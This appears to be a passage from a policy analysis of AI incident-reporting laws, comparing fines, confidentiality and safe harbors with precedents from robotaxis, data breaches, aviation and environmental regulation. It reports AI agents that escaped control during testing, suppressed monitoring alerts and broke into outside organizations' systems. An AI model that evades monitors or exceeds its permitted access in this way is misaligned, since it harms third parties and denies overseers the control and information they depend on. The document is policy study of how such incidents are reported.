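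In the earlier example, a report costs the developer $30 million, exposure is $100 million, and outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out about an unreported incident. The developer reports only if K, the penalty for not reporting, is above $50 million. Under SB 53, K is at most $1 million, so silence has an expected cost of at most $20.2 million. New York's original $30 million fine for repeat violations would have raised that to $26 million, which is still less than the cost of a report. The EU's maximum for a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue is $390 million, which is large enough only if the developer thinks the Commission would have more than about a one in eight chance of imposing it in full once the incident was discovered.

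Raising the chance that outsiders find out has a much bigger effect than raising the fine, because a developer caught staying silent loses the whole exposure of $100 million, and the fine only adds to that. If the chance rises from 20% to 30%, the expected cost of silence is $30.3 million even with a fine of only $1 million, and the developer reports. If the chance stayed at 20%, California would have to raise its maximum fine about fiftyfold to get the same result. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the exposure is much larger than the fine.

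A high maximum fine is also a poor guide to the fine a regulator will impose. The EU's data protection law lets regulators fine companies up to 2% of worldwide revenue for reporting a personal data breach late. In 2020 Ireland's regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for missing the 72-hour deadline, less than 1% of the roughly $60 million it could have imposed. Twitter's Irish company argued that the 72 hours had started only when its own data protection officer heard about the breach, several days after staff at its American parent company had recognized it. The regulator rejected this argument. If the Commission takes the same view, an AI developer won't gain time by keeping news of an incident from its compliance staff, but the fine for reporting late may still be small.

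### Has any AI developer paid?

By early December 2026, no authority had announced a penalty against an AI developer for a missing or late incident report. This is weak evidence about how strict enforcement will be. SB 53 had applied for only eleven months, and California had decided that the best-known incident of the year wasn't reportable. The Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, and New York's and Illinois's reporting duties hadn't begun.

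Two accusations against OpenAI in 2026 concerned parts of SB 53 other than incident reporting. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments, which the law makes binding. In September, Forlini (2026) reported a similar claim about risk assessments that OpenAI had promised to publish. The maximum penalty for violating these duties is $1 million, the same as for failing to report an incident.

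California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's testing practices, but under much older laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper oversight. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders that would change how the company works.

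The penalty per violation is small, but courts can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Nobody knows how a court would count violations in OpenAI's statements, or whether it will find the statements misleading.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that its efforts since the breach have been extensive and transparent (Boone, 2026,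 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Other developers could take this suit as a reason to disclose every incident or as a reason to disclose nothing. Bonta attacks the company for leaving incidents out, but Boone reports that he also cites OpenAI's October announcement that agents inside the company had managed to suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that had announced nothing would have given him less to cite, and possibly no reason to investigate.

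### What Cruise left out

The closest tested case of an incomplete report about an autonomous system involves Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

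The next day, Cruise's staff met several authorities. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate its response, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings began. Cruise's staff had planned to play the full video without describing what it showed. In some meetings a poor internet connection interfered with the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no evidence of a plan to deceive them.

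California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that it had learned of the dragging from another agency and had received the full video only on October 13. Cruise said it had shown the whole video at the first meeting. The authorities acted as follows:

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500, after Cruise had first offered $75,000 |
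| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred for three years; Cruise admitted filing a false report |

Cruise's fines add up to about $2.1 million, but its other losses were far larger. The company stopped driverless operations across the country within days of losing its California permits, and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and in December it dismissed nine other leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff. It reportedly paid the pedestrian at least $8 million, several times the total fines. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after putting more than $10 billion into it.

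The missing sentence about the dragging explains only part of this. The DMV suspended the permits partly because it judged the cars unsafe, and it might have done so even if the report had been complete. Cruise was also losing billions of dollars a year, and General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding when it pulled out. But because of the omission, the crash also raised doubts about whether any regulator could trust the company.

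Higher fines might not have changed what Cruise did. Emergency workers had found the woman under the car and the company's own cameras had recorded the incident, so the dragging was almost certain to become known. A company calculating its own interest would have reported it. Cruise's failure looks more like bad judgment under pressure, which fines do little to prevent, than a calculated decision.

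The sanction that hurt Cruise most was the suspension of its robotaxi permit, which let the DMV stop its business in a day. California has no such power over AI developers, because they don't need a state permit to train or release a frontier model. The state can ask a court for an order, as Bonta has done, but that takes longer. The European Commission's powers are closer to the DMV's, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

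### A federal rule with daily fines

Cruise had to send its written reports to NHTSA under the agency's June 2021 Standing General Order. The order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and crashes involving driver-assistance systems that were in use within 30 seconds of the impact. They have to report whether or not the technology was at fault, so a company can't leave out a crash by deciding that its software worked properly.

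The maximum penalty is about $27,900 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single report filed six months late could therefore cost about $5 million. Under SB 53, the same delay would cost at most $1 million.

NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer have to report some of the less serious ones involving driver assistance. A longer deadline may improve the reports, since a company knows more about a crash after five days, but it wouldn't have helped with Cruise, which knew about the dragging on the first day and still left it out of its ten-day report.

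NHTSA has collected thousands of reports and imposed few penalties, the best known being Cruise's $1.5 million. In August 2025 it opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it. No fine is on the public record. If that explanation is right, this was a failure of detection, which is hard to punish because the deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash. NHTSA has to work out what information had reached Tesla, and when, from records that Tesla holds.

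### Can an executive go to prison for keeping quiet?

Companies pay the fines, and the managers who decided not to report an incident may have left by then. Managers can also be prosecuted personally, as Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, was.

In November 2016 Sullivan testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach. Ten days later, hackers told him that they had stolen company data, which included records of about 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its program for rewarding people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan told neither the FTC nor the public. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later and fired Sullivan, and in 2018 Uber paid the states $148 million to settle their claims.

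A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing about a felony and taking steps to conceal it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. The judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that the next person in his position should expect custody. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

This precedent is narrower than it may sound. The obstruction charge against Sullivan depended on a federal investigation that was already under way, and the misprision charge depended on hackers having committed a felony. Neither charge was for missing a deadline. If an AI agent breaks into a company during a test and no human intended it, there may be no felony for an executive to conceal. The precedent would fit much better if human intruders stole model weights.

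Cruise's criminal case also depended on the company having filed its false report with a federal agency, NHTSA. US law imposes no broad duty on AI developers to report incidents to the federal government, so a developer can avoid the risk of prosecution for a false report by not reporting. A developer that reports voluntarily takes on that risk, although an honest mistake isn't a crime.

The threat of prosecution deters an individual much more than a fine of 0.008% of the company's revenue. But it also gives executives a reason to avoid hearing about incidents, since they may face charges for hiding one they know about and are usually safe if they never learn of it.

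### Would higher fines help?

The case for raising the state fines is that they now add almost nothing to what a developer loses by not reporting, so a developer that already expects to lose by reporting has no financial reason to comply. A fine based on revenue, like the EU's, would remain large enough to matter as companies grow, and companies that report wouldn't have to pay it. There are three serious objections, though.

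Companies afraid of large fines may report so much that regulators struggle to find the important cases. Something like this happened in Britain after the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018. By September the UK regulator was getting about 500 calls a week about breaches, and roughly a third of them did not need to be reported. The problem seems manageable for AI for now, because there are few frontier developers and the state laws' definitions are very narrow. But monitoring software can produce millions of alerts. Anthropic's filters flagged 9.2 million transcripts in one search, and a company facing a nine-figure fine might forward many borderline cases.

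Higher fines may lead companies to read the law more narrowly instead of reporting more. Honda failed to tell NHTSA about 1,729 claims of death or injury over eleven years, and paid $70 million in 2015, the highest penalty then available for its two violations. Honda blamed data errors and an overly narrow reading of what counted as written notice of a claim. The AI laws are easier to read narrowly than the rule Honda broke, because a company can dispute whether a model deceived anyone and whether catastrophic risk materially increased. A larger fine gives the company more reason to pay lawyers to argue that neither happened. A clearer definition of a reportable incident, such as any unauthorized access to an outside system, would do more to prevent narrow readings than a larger fine.

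The remaining objection is that fines for concealment can give developers a stronger reason not to look for incidents, as the earlier model showed. This effect has a limit. Once K is high enough that the developer would report whatever it found, raising it further changes nothing, because the developer would never pay the fine. Even a huge fine therefore deters looking no more than having to report every finding would, and that won't deter the developer if reporting does it little harm.

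On balance, the state fines are too low, but raising them wouldn't achieve much without a better chance of catching a developer that stays silent. Authorities can improve that chance by asking developers about incidents. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, and by mid-November OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control, although SB 53 hadn't required it to report the best known of them. The European Commission can go further, because the AI Act lets it fine a developer up to 3% of revenue for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request for information. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, but not that a serious incident took place.

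## Does keeping reports confidential make them more candid?

A developer that fears lawsuits and bad press might report more, and in more detail, if it trusted the authority to keep its reports confidential. All the AI reporting laws provide for some confidentiality. But they offer little to a developer worried about being sued, because a report withheld from the public can still be available to regulators and plaintiffs.

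### Four kinds of protection

Suppose a law required the developer to report that its agent had copied a supplier's files, and the developer admitted in the report to the closed alert and the two earlier cases. Several people would like to read this report, and the developer would need a different protection against each of them.

| Protection | Whom it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
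| Exemption from public-records requests | A journalist who asks the authority for a copy | The authority can pass the report to other officials, and the supplier can demand the developer's own copy in a lawsuit |
| Limits on sharing between agencies | A privacy regulator or prosecutor who wants to see the report | The agency that received the report can act on it |
| Bar on use by regulators | An official who wants to fine the developer over the two earlier cases | The supplier can sue and show the report to a jury |
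| Bar on use in civil suits | The supplier's lawyers | The supplier can still get the logs and question the employee who closed the alert |

A law can grant any of these protections without the others, so a report can be public and still do its subject little harm in court. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, publishes its accident reports, but federal law doesn't allow anyone to use them in a suit for damages. Courts do admit the purely factual reports written by the Board's investigators.

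### What the AI laws promise

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so the Office of Emergency Services can refuse a journalist's request for one. According to the text published by AGORA, the office or the attorney general may still send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

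The office must also give the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. Under Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, the first summary is due on January 1, 2027.

New York's exemption is similar, but its office may share a report with any government body and must consider sending it to the attorney general, who enforces the law. Under the New York State Senate's text, shared copies stay exempt from the state's records law, but that records law doesn't bind federal agencies. In Illinois, developers send every report directly to the attorney general. New York's annual summaries start in 2028, and the Illinois General Assembly set a deadline of January 1, 2029, for that state's first summary.

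Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, other confidential business information, and interests such as public security. It still allows authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Commission can share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Article 78 is less absolute than the American exemptions, because the EU's general rules on access to documents can require the release of commercially sensitive material if there is an overriding public interest.

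None of these laws stops an authority from using a report against the company that wrote it. If the two earlier cases in the imagined report were reportable, the developer would be admitting to two violations.

### Do any of these laws keep a report out of a lawsuit?

These confidentiality provisions don't keep incident reports out of lawsuits. An exemption from public-records requests limits what the government must disclose on request, and California's records act expressly preserves litigants' discovery rights. The three state AI laws each preserve all rights and remedies under existing law. A supplier that sues the developer can still demand the developer's copy of the report. Article 78 of the EU AI Act likewise does not bar the use of a report as evidence.

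The exemptions do help a developer when the victim hasn't noticed the incident and so can't sue. In the earlier example, silence cost the developer about $20.2 million and a report cost $30 million. Suppose $5 million of the $30 million is certain, and the other $25 million, for lawsuits and lost customers, arises only if the news gets out. The developer will then report if it thinks the chance of the news getting out is below about 61%. It may therefore report if it trusts the agency to keep the report confidential, but stay silent if it expects the agency to share copies.

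But this incentive works only if the supplier doesn't find out about the incident. If the law also required the developer to tell the supplier, most of the $25 million cost would return, and the public-records exemption would do little to encourage reporting.

### The protections for cyber incident reports

Congress has gone much further for reports of cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. It includes all four protections:

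- The reports are exempt from federal and state public-records laws.
- Federal agencies may share and use them only for listed purposes, such as stopping a threat or prosecuting the attackers.
- Regulators can't punish a company using information that they obtained solely from its report, unless they have agreed to accept these reports in place of their own.
- Nobody can obtain the report in litigation discovery or use it as evidence.

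The act also gives companies a reason to report rather than wait for a subpoena, because CISA can pass subpoenaed information to prosecutors and regulators.

The bar on evidence covers the report and any document the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing it. An engineer's analysis that the company also used to repair its systems gets no protection. Capital One had a similar problem with Mandiant's report. So although CIRCIA makes it safer for a company to be frank with CISA, writing a frank analysis is as risky as before.

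Nobody knows yet whether the protections improve reporting, because the duty to report hasn't taken effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on November 10 that the final rule had been under White House review since October 1. CISA had already missed its October 2025 deadline. The rule's text isn't public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, lists points companies may still want to contest, including which incidents count and what a report has to contain. For now only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Other organizations can report voluntarily, and an older program can protect what they submit from disclosure.

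Companies also have to believe that the protection will last. An earlier law that shielded companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats expired on October 1, 2025. Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until January 30, 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. An AI developer deciding how much to write down about an incident would have to guess whether Congress would let similar protection lapse.

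CIRCIA would also be an awkward template for AI incidents. Companies that report under it are mostly victims of attacks. An AI developer may be reporting that its own model attacked someone else, so a bar on using the report would take evidence away from the victim and protect the developer whose model did the harm.

### The privilege for hospital safety reports

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the analysis as well as the report. A hospital that wants to learn from a mistake can prepare an account of it for a patient safety organization, an outside body that collects these accounts from many hospitals and has no power to punish them. The account is then privileged, so patients who sue can't obtain it, and neither can most regulators, with a narrow exception for evidence of a crime. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other original records,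 so the patient can still use those to prove what happened.

The act has been fully in force since 2009, and courts still disagree about what it covers. Much of the litigation concerns documents that have two purposes:

- An Illinois appeals court ruled in 2012 that the state's licensing department couldn't obtain the pharmacy chain Walgreens' reports of medication errors, because the company had prepared them for a patient safety organization.
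- Kentucky's supreme court held in 2014 that a hospital couldn't withhold an incident report that state rules required it to make. Two years later it softened this, and largely left the protected files alone if the hospital had met its state duties some other way.
- Florida's supreme court ruled in 2017 that patients could see records of adverse incidents that state law required, relying partly on a right of access that voters had added to the state constitution.
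- A federal appeals court held in 2024 that a document can be privileged even if the hospital also uses it for other purposes.

The Kentucky and Florida cases matter most for AI. They suggest that this kind of privilege works best for voluntary analysis, and that courts will resist when a company uses it to hide something another law requires it to record. A developer could send the authority a short mandatory report without special protection, and a longer account of what went wrong to a body that can't fine the developer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, since the two goals often call for opposite designs. It suggests that lawmakers who want both may need separate systems.

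The table compares the protections in all six laws.

| Law | Public-records requests | Sharing with other agencies | Use by regulators | Use in civil suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Exempt | Listed officials and appropriate agencies | Allowed | Allowed |
| New York, RAISE Act | Exempt | Any government body | Allowed | Allowed |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Exempt | Listed officials and appropriate agencies | Allowed | Allowed |
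| EU AI Act | Partly protected | EU authorities and some foreign regulators | Allowed | No specific bar |
| CIRCIA | Exempt | Federal agencies, for listed purposes | Mostly barred | Barred for the report, allowed for the underlying records |
| Patient safety act | Exempt | Narrow exceptions | Mostly barred | Barred for the analysis, allowed for original records |

### Does protection bring in more reports?

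The evidence that confidentiality makes reports more candid is weaker than the number of these laws would suggest. In a 2005 survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from litigation discovery. But the survey only measured what doctors expected to do, and an individual doctor's worries about a malpractice suit may not match those of a company with its own legal department.

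In 2019, federal inspectors found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals participated in the scheme by working with a patient safety organization. This figure doesn't measure how many more incidents those hospitals reported because of the privilege, or how much more candid their reports became.

Fear of lawsuits may also explain less of the silence than critics assume. The same inspectors had earlier examined harm that a sample of Medicare patients suffered in October 2008. Staff hadn't reported 86% of the events even to their own hospital's system, in most cases because they didn't think the event needed reporting. The privilege's detailed rules took effect three months later, so this isn't a test of the privilege. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake with the agents' message board, and a promise of confidentiality wouldn't have corrected it.

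A confidential system can also fail because companies see little benefit in joining. American railroads have one modeled on aviation's, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some of those later left because they found it ineffective. AI developers compete harder with one another than railroads do, and might be even more reluctant to join.

Barring the use of written analyses in civil lawsuits would probably make some of them franker, since lawyers have told investigators not to write them because they could be used that way. There is much less reason to think that the public-records exemptions in the AI laws have this effect, because the state forms ask for only a short statement, which a developer can write without admitting much.

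### What the public loses

The Hugging Face breach provides the best argument against confidential reporting. Arnold and Llerena write that many of the questions about it came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors, who could join in because the discussion was public. If OpenAI had told only a state agency, the agency would have had to think of the questions itself, and Anthropic might never have searched its own logs.

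Supporters of confidentiality can answer that the choice is often between a secret report and no report. That is a good argument for incidents that only the developer can see, but not for those that would have come out anyway, like this one. Here, a promise of secrecy would have gained the authority little and could have done the public great harm.

A harder problem with confidentiality is that victims may not learn they were affected. Two of the organizations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed, and needed to know so that they could change passwords and check for damage. The state AI laws require a report to an authority but contain no general duty to tell the victim. Even if the report stays confidential, the law could require the developer to tell affected organizations the basic facts. That would bring back some of the lawsuits that developers fear, but keeping victims uninformed to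 encourage candor would leave them exposed to further harm.

Agencies may also fail to act on what they receive. In 2007 and 2010, the road-safety regulator NHTSA decided not to investigate airbags that hadn't opened in crashes of General Motors' small cars, although it had drivers' complaints and GM's own reports. The cause, a faulty ignition switch, came to light largely through a lawsuit by a dead driver's parents, whose engineer found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. GM recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually linked the switch to 124 deaths. A rule that kept the company's internal documents out of court could have hidden the fault for longer.

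Barring regulators from using reports has its own drawback, because some reports do good by exposing careless companies to punishment. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumers filed about 10% fewer identity theft complaints after states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Companies may have become more careful because they would have to report breaches to an official who could sue them.

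### Tesla's redacted crash reports

NHTSA publishes data from the crash reports that companies file under its Standing General Order. A company can ask the agency to withhold the narrative, the part that describes what happened, as confidential business information. Tesla did this routinely, including for its robotaxi crashes in Austin in 2025. The public data showed when and roughly where a Tesla had crashed and how badly people were hurt, but the narrative was redacted. Waymo, Tesla's main competitor in robotaxis, left most of its narratives public.

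NHTSA had the full text of Tesla's reports and could investigate. But outsiders couldn't tell whether a Tesla had hit something or been rear-ended at a red light, so they couldn't fairly compare Tesla's software with Waymo's. Confidentiality also favored the less open company, since journalists could quote an embarrassing sentence from Waymo's reports but not from Tesla's. It may have made Tesla's narratives more candid, but nobody outside NHTSA and the company could check.

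### Publishing part of a report, or publishing it later

Lawmakers could keep reports confidential for a limited time and then publish them. California's legislature justified the exemption in SB 53 by the danger that releasing a report could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and didn't mention candor. Those dangers usually fade once the developer has repaired the fault, yet the exemption has no end date. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a similar rule could work for AI incidents.

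Delay protects developers much less from lawsuits. Victims typically have years to sue, and the period often starts only when they learn of the harm. A delay long enough to protect the developer from lawsuits would make the report useless to everyone else.

Another option is to split the report. The public part could give the date, what the model did, whom it affected and whether the fault is fixed, and a confidential annex could hold the prompts, the security details and the analysis of causes. Illinois will use this design for the annual audits it requires from 2028. A large developer will have to publish the auditor's report with redactions, describe and justify what it removed, and keep the full version until five years after the model is no longer in use. The state laws don't extend this to incident reports. If they did, Tesla's example suggests that the authority should decide what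 goes into the annex, because a company that decides for itself can put its entire account of the incident there.

Developers can also submit the two parts at different times. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would interfere with the response to an incident, the developer send a simple notice first and give the details once the incident is over or when officials ask. The developer would then have less reason to guess at causes in the first days, as Anthropic did in July.

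### Why anonymity is hard with so few developers

A third option is to share the lessons without the company's name. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary federal hub where only the staff would know who sent each report. Contributors who let the hub share a redacted version anonymously could see other contributors' reports early or in more detail. This would help the three developers in the earlier example, each of which lost 10 by reporting and gained 16 if the others reported. If only contributors could read the reports, a developer that stayed silent would avoid losing 10 but miss out on the 16, so it would do better to report if it expected the others to.

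However, anonymity protects a company only when many others could have filed the same report. CIRCIA's proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organizations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*, so a summary that mentions an attack on a water company reveals little about which company it was. But only a handful of companies train frontier models. Suppose California's summary mentioned an agent that had broken into a cloud provider during a test, and only five developers could have been responsible. Reporters would call all five. The four that weren't responsible would deny it, and the fifth would have to lie, admit it or decline to comment, which reporters would treat as an admission.

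The state could make the developer harder to identify by leaving out what the agent attacked, how it escaped and what kind of test it was in, but other developers need those details to check their own systems. It could also wait until it had enough reports to combine, but that might take years because the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow. With so few companies, one phone call could be enough to identify the developer, so it may be more realistic to name it and keep its analysis of causes out of court than to promise anonymity.

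## Would a safe harbor bring in more reports, or only excuse failures?

A safe harbor softens the legal consequences for developers that report incidents promptly. Confidentiality limits who can read a report, but it mostly doesn't change what an authority or a court can do to the developer that wrote it.

In the earlier example, a report costs the developer $30 million, and an unreported incident costs it $101 million if outsiders find out. The developer therefore reports if it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 30%. Suppose a safe harbor halves the cost of a report to $15 million. The developer now reports if the chance is above about 15%, so the authority gains reports of incidents between the two thresholds. The developer still doesn't report incidents below 15%. It would have reported those above 30% anyway, so the safe harbor saves it $15 million on each without bringing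 in any more reports. Almost any safe harbor will both bring in some reports and excuse some failures, and its conditions determine how much it does of each.

### Four designs and what they give up

The mildest safe harbor reduces fines for companies that report their own violations, so the authority gives up only money. A stronger version bars regulators from acting on what a report reveals, as the cyber reporting law CIRCIA mostly does. The authority then loses both the fine and its easiest evidence. Victims can still sue under either design.

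The other two designs affect victims directly. Under a presumption of due care, a court assumes that a company took reasonable care if it followed a recognized standard, unless the victim proves otherwise. Victims already have to prove carelessness in a negligence case, so the presumption matters mostly when the victim needs stronger evidence to overcome it. A similar Ohio law, in place since 2018, gives a company sued over a data breach a defense if its security program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework. Under immunity from damages, the victim can't recover any damages from the company, however good the evidence.

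The table applies these designs to the earlier example. It assumes that the $30 million cost of a report consists of a $1 million fine, $4 million for investigations and other regulatory action, $15 million for lawsuits and $10 million for lost customers. Each design includes the protections in the rows above it, and the presumption halves the cost of lawsuits.

| Design | Usual conditions | Usual exclusions | Who loses a remedy | Developer reports if the chance of outsiders finding out is above |
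|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | None | None | Nobody | 30% |
| No fine for a prompt self-report | The company found the violation itself and repairs it | Repeat violations, serious harm | The authority loses the fine | 29% |
| No regulatory action based on the report | The report is prompt and honest | Crimes, deliberate violations | The authority also loses its easiest evidence | 25% |
| Presumption of due care | The company followed a recognized standard | Recklessness, deceit | Victims who can't get evidence of carelessness | 17% |
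| Immunity from damages | The company holds a certificate or meets a standard | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence | Every victim the immunity covers | 10% |

California could waive its entire $1 million fine and get hardly any more reports, because the fine is a small part of what a report costs the developer. In this example, the only designs that would substantially increase reporting take something away from victims, and none of them reduces the loss of customers.

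### How pilots report their mistakes to NASA

Supporters of safe harbors for AI usually point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

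The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots didn't trust it, because the FAA could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over the job of receiving the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what happened, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
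2. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can deal with it, without naming the reporter.
3. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and returns the strip to the reporter with a date stamp.
4. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA publishes lessons from them in a newsletter.
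5. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way and opens a case, the reporter can produce the strip. The FAA may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension.

To get the waiver, the reporter must have filed within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the reporter in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a pilot isn't competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

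In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes an incident he reported to NASA. Another radio call had blocked part of a controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter restricted airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. No harm resulted, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day. He reported it because NASA had no power to punish him and no interest in assigning blame.

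The system works like insurance. The report doesn't tell the enforcer who broke the rule, so filing it adds almost no risk, and it protects the pilot if the FAA finds out anyway. A safe harbor in which an AI developer reports directly to its regulator lacks this feature, because the report itself tells the regulator about the violation. An AI version could separate the two roles. The developer would report to a body with no power to fine it, and would show its dated receipt only if the incident surfaced later. (With so few frontier developers, though, removing the company's name might not hide much.)

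NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. It warns that because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, and the counts are at best a minimum. Airline crews file most of the reports. Pilots have the most reason to file after an error that a controller has seen, so the reports probably overrepresent mistakes that the FAA could have learned about anyway. This does little harm in aviation, because other pilots can learn as much from those mistakes as from ones that nobody saw.

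### Does the protection work for companies as well as pilots?

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 usefully distinguishes between workers and the organizations they work for. Aviation staff must report listed safety events to their organization, normally within 72 hours, and the organization has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. In exchange, staff get a "just culture", in which employers may not penalize them for honest mistakes that they report, and governments may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they know about only from a report. National criminal law still applies, and the protection does not cover willful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

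A similar rule for AI would protect an engineer who looked at an alert and wrongly advised that a test could continue, as OpenAI's staff did on June 27. The engineer could explain the mistake without fearing for their job, and the company would still have to give the authority a full report.

There are good reasons to be more careful about protecting the company. A pilot who makes a mistake may die in the crash, while an AI developer's mistakes mostly harm other people. A company can also decide in advance how much to spend on safety, taking into account what a report would cost it. In a comment on CircleID's article, Justin Philip Flores adds that controllers and military radar operators can see a plane without its pilot's help, whereas the public knew nothing about the AI break-ins until companies chose to disclose them. He doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept limited immunity for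 AI companies. Accascina called this a very good point but replied that a shared record of incidents is still better than no system.

Aviation has a safe harbor for companies. Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that reports its own violation before the agency learns of it can get a letter of correction instead of a fine. The violation must be inadvertent, and the airline must stop it immediately and then make a lasting fix.

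In March 2007, Southwest Airlines used the program to tell the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 planes. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights while overdue for inspection. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let them keep flying, and they made another 1,451 flights before Southwest had dealt with them all. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and Congress held hearings in 2008. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The program's rules required Southwest to stop the violation at once, but the supervisor didn't enforce them. Because the disclosure was confidential, passengers had no way to find out.

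### What happened when polluters reported themselves

The best evidence on companies comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose Audit Policy has offered reduced penalties since 1995. The EPA's fines have two parts. One recovers the money a company saved by breaking the rules, and the other punishes it according to how serious the violation was. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions doesn't pay the second part. If it meets all of them except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program, it gets 75% off the second part. The EPA normally still collects the savings so that companies don't profit from the violation.

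The main conditions are:

- The company finds the violation through its own efforts, and not through monitoring that the law already requires.
- It tells the EPA within 21 days, before an inspector, a plaintiff or a whistleblower has brought the violation to light.
- It corrects the violation, normally within 60 days, remedies the harm and takes steps to prevent another.
- It hasn't had the same or a closely related violation at the same site within three years.
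- The violation didn't cause serious actual harm or an imminent danger.

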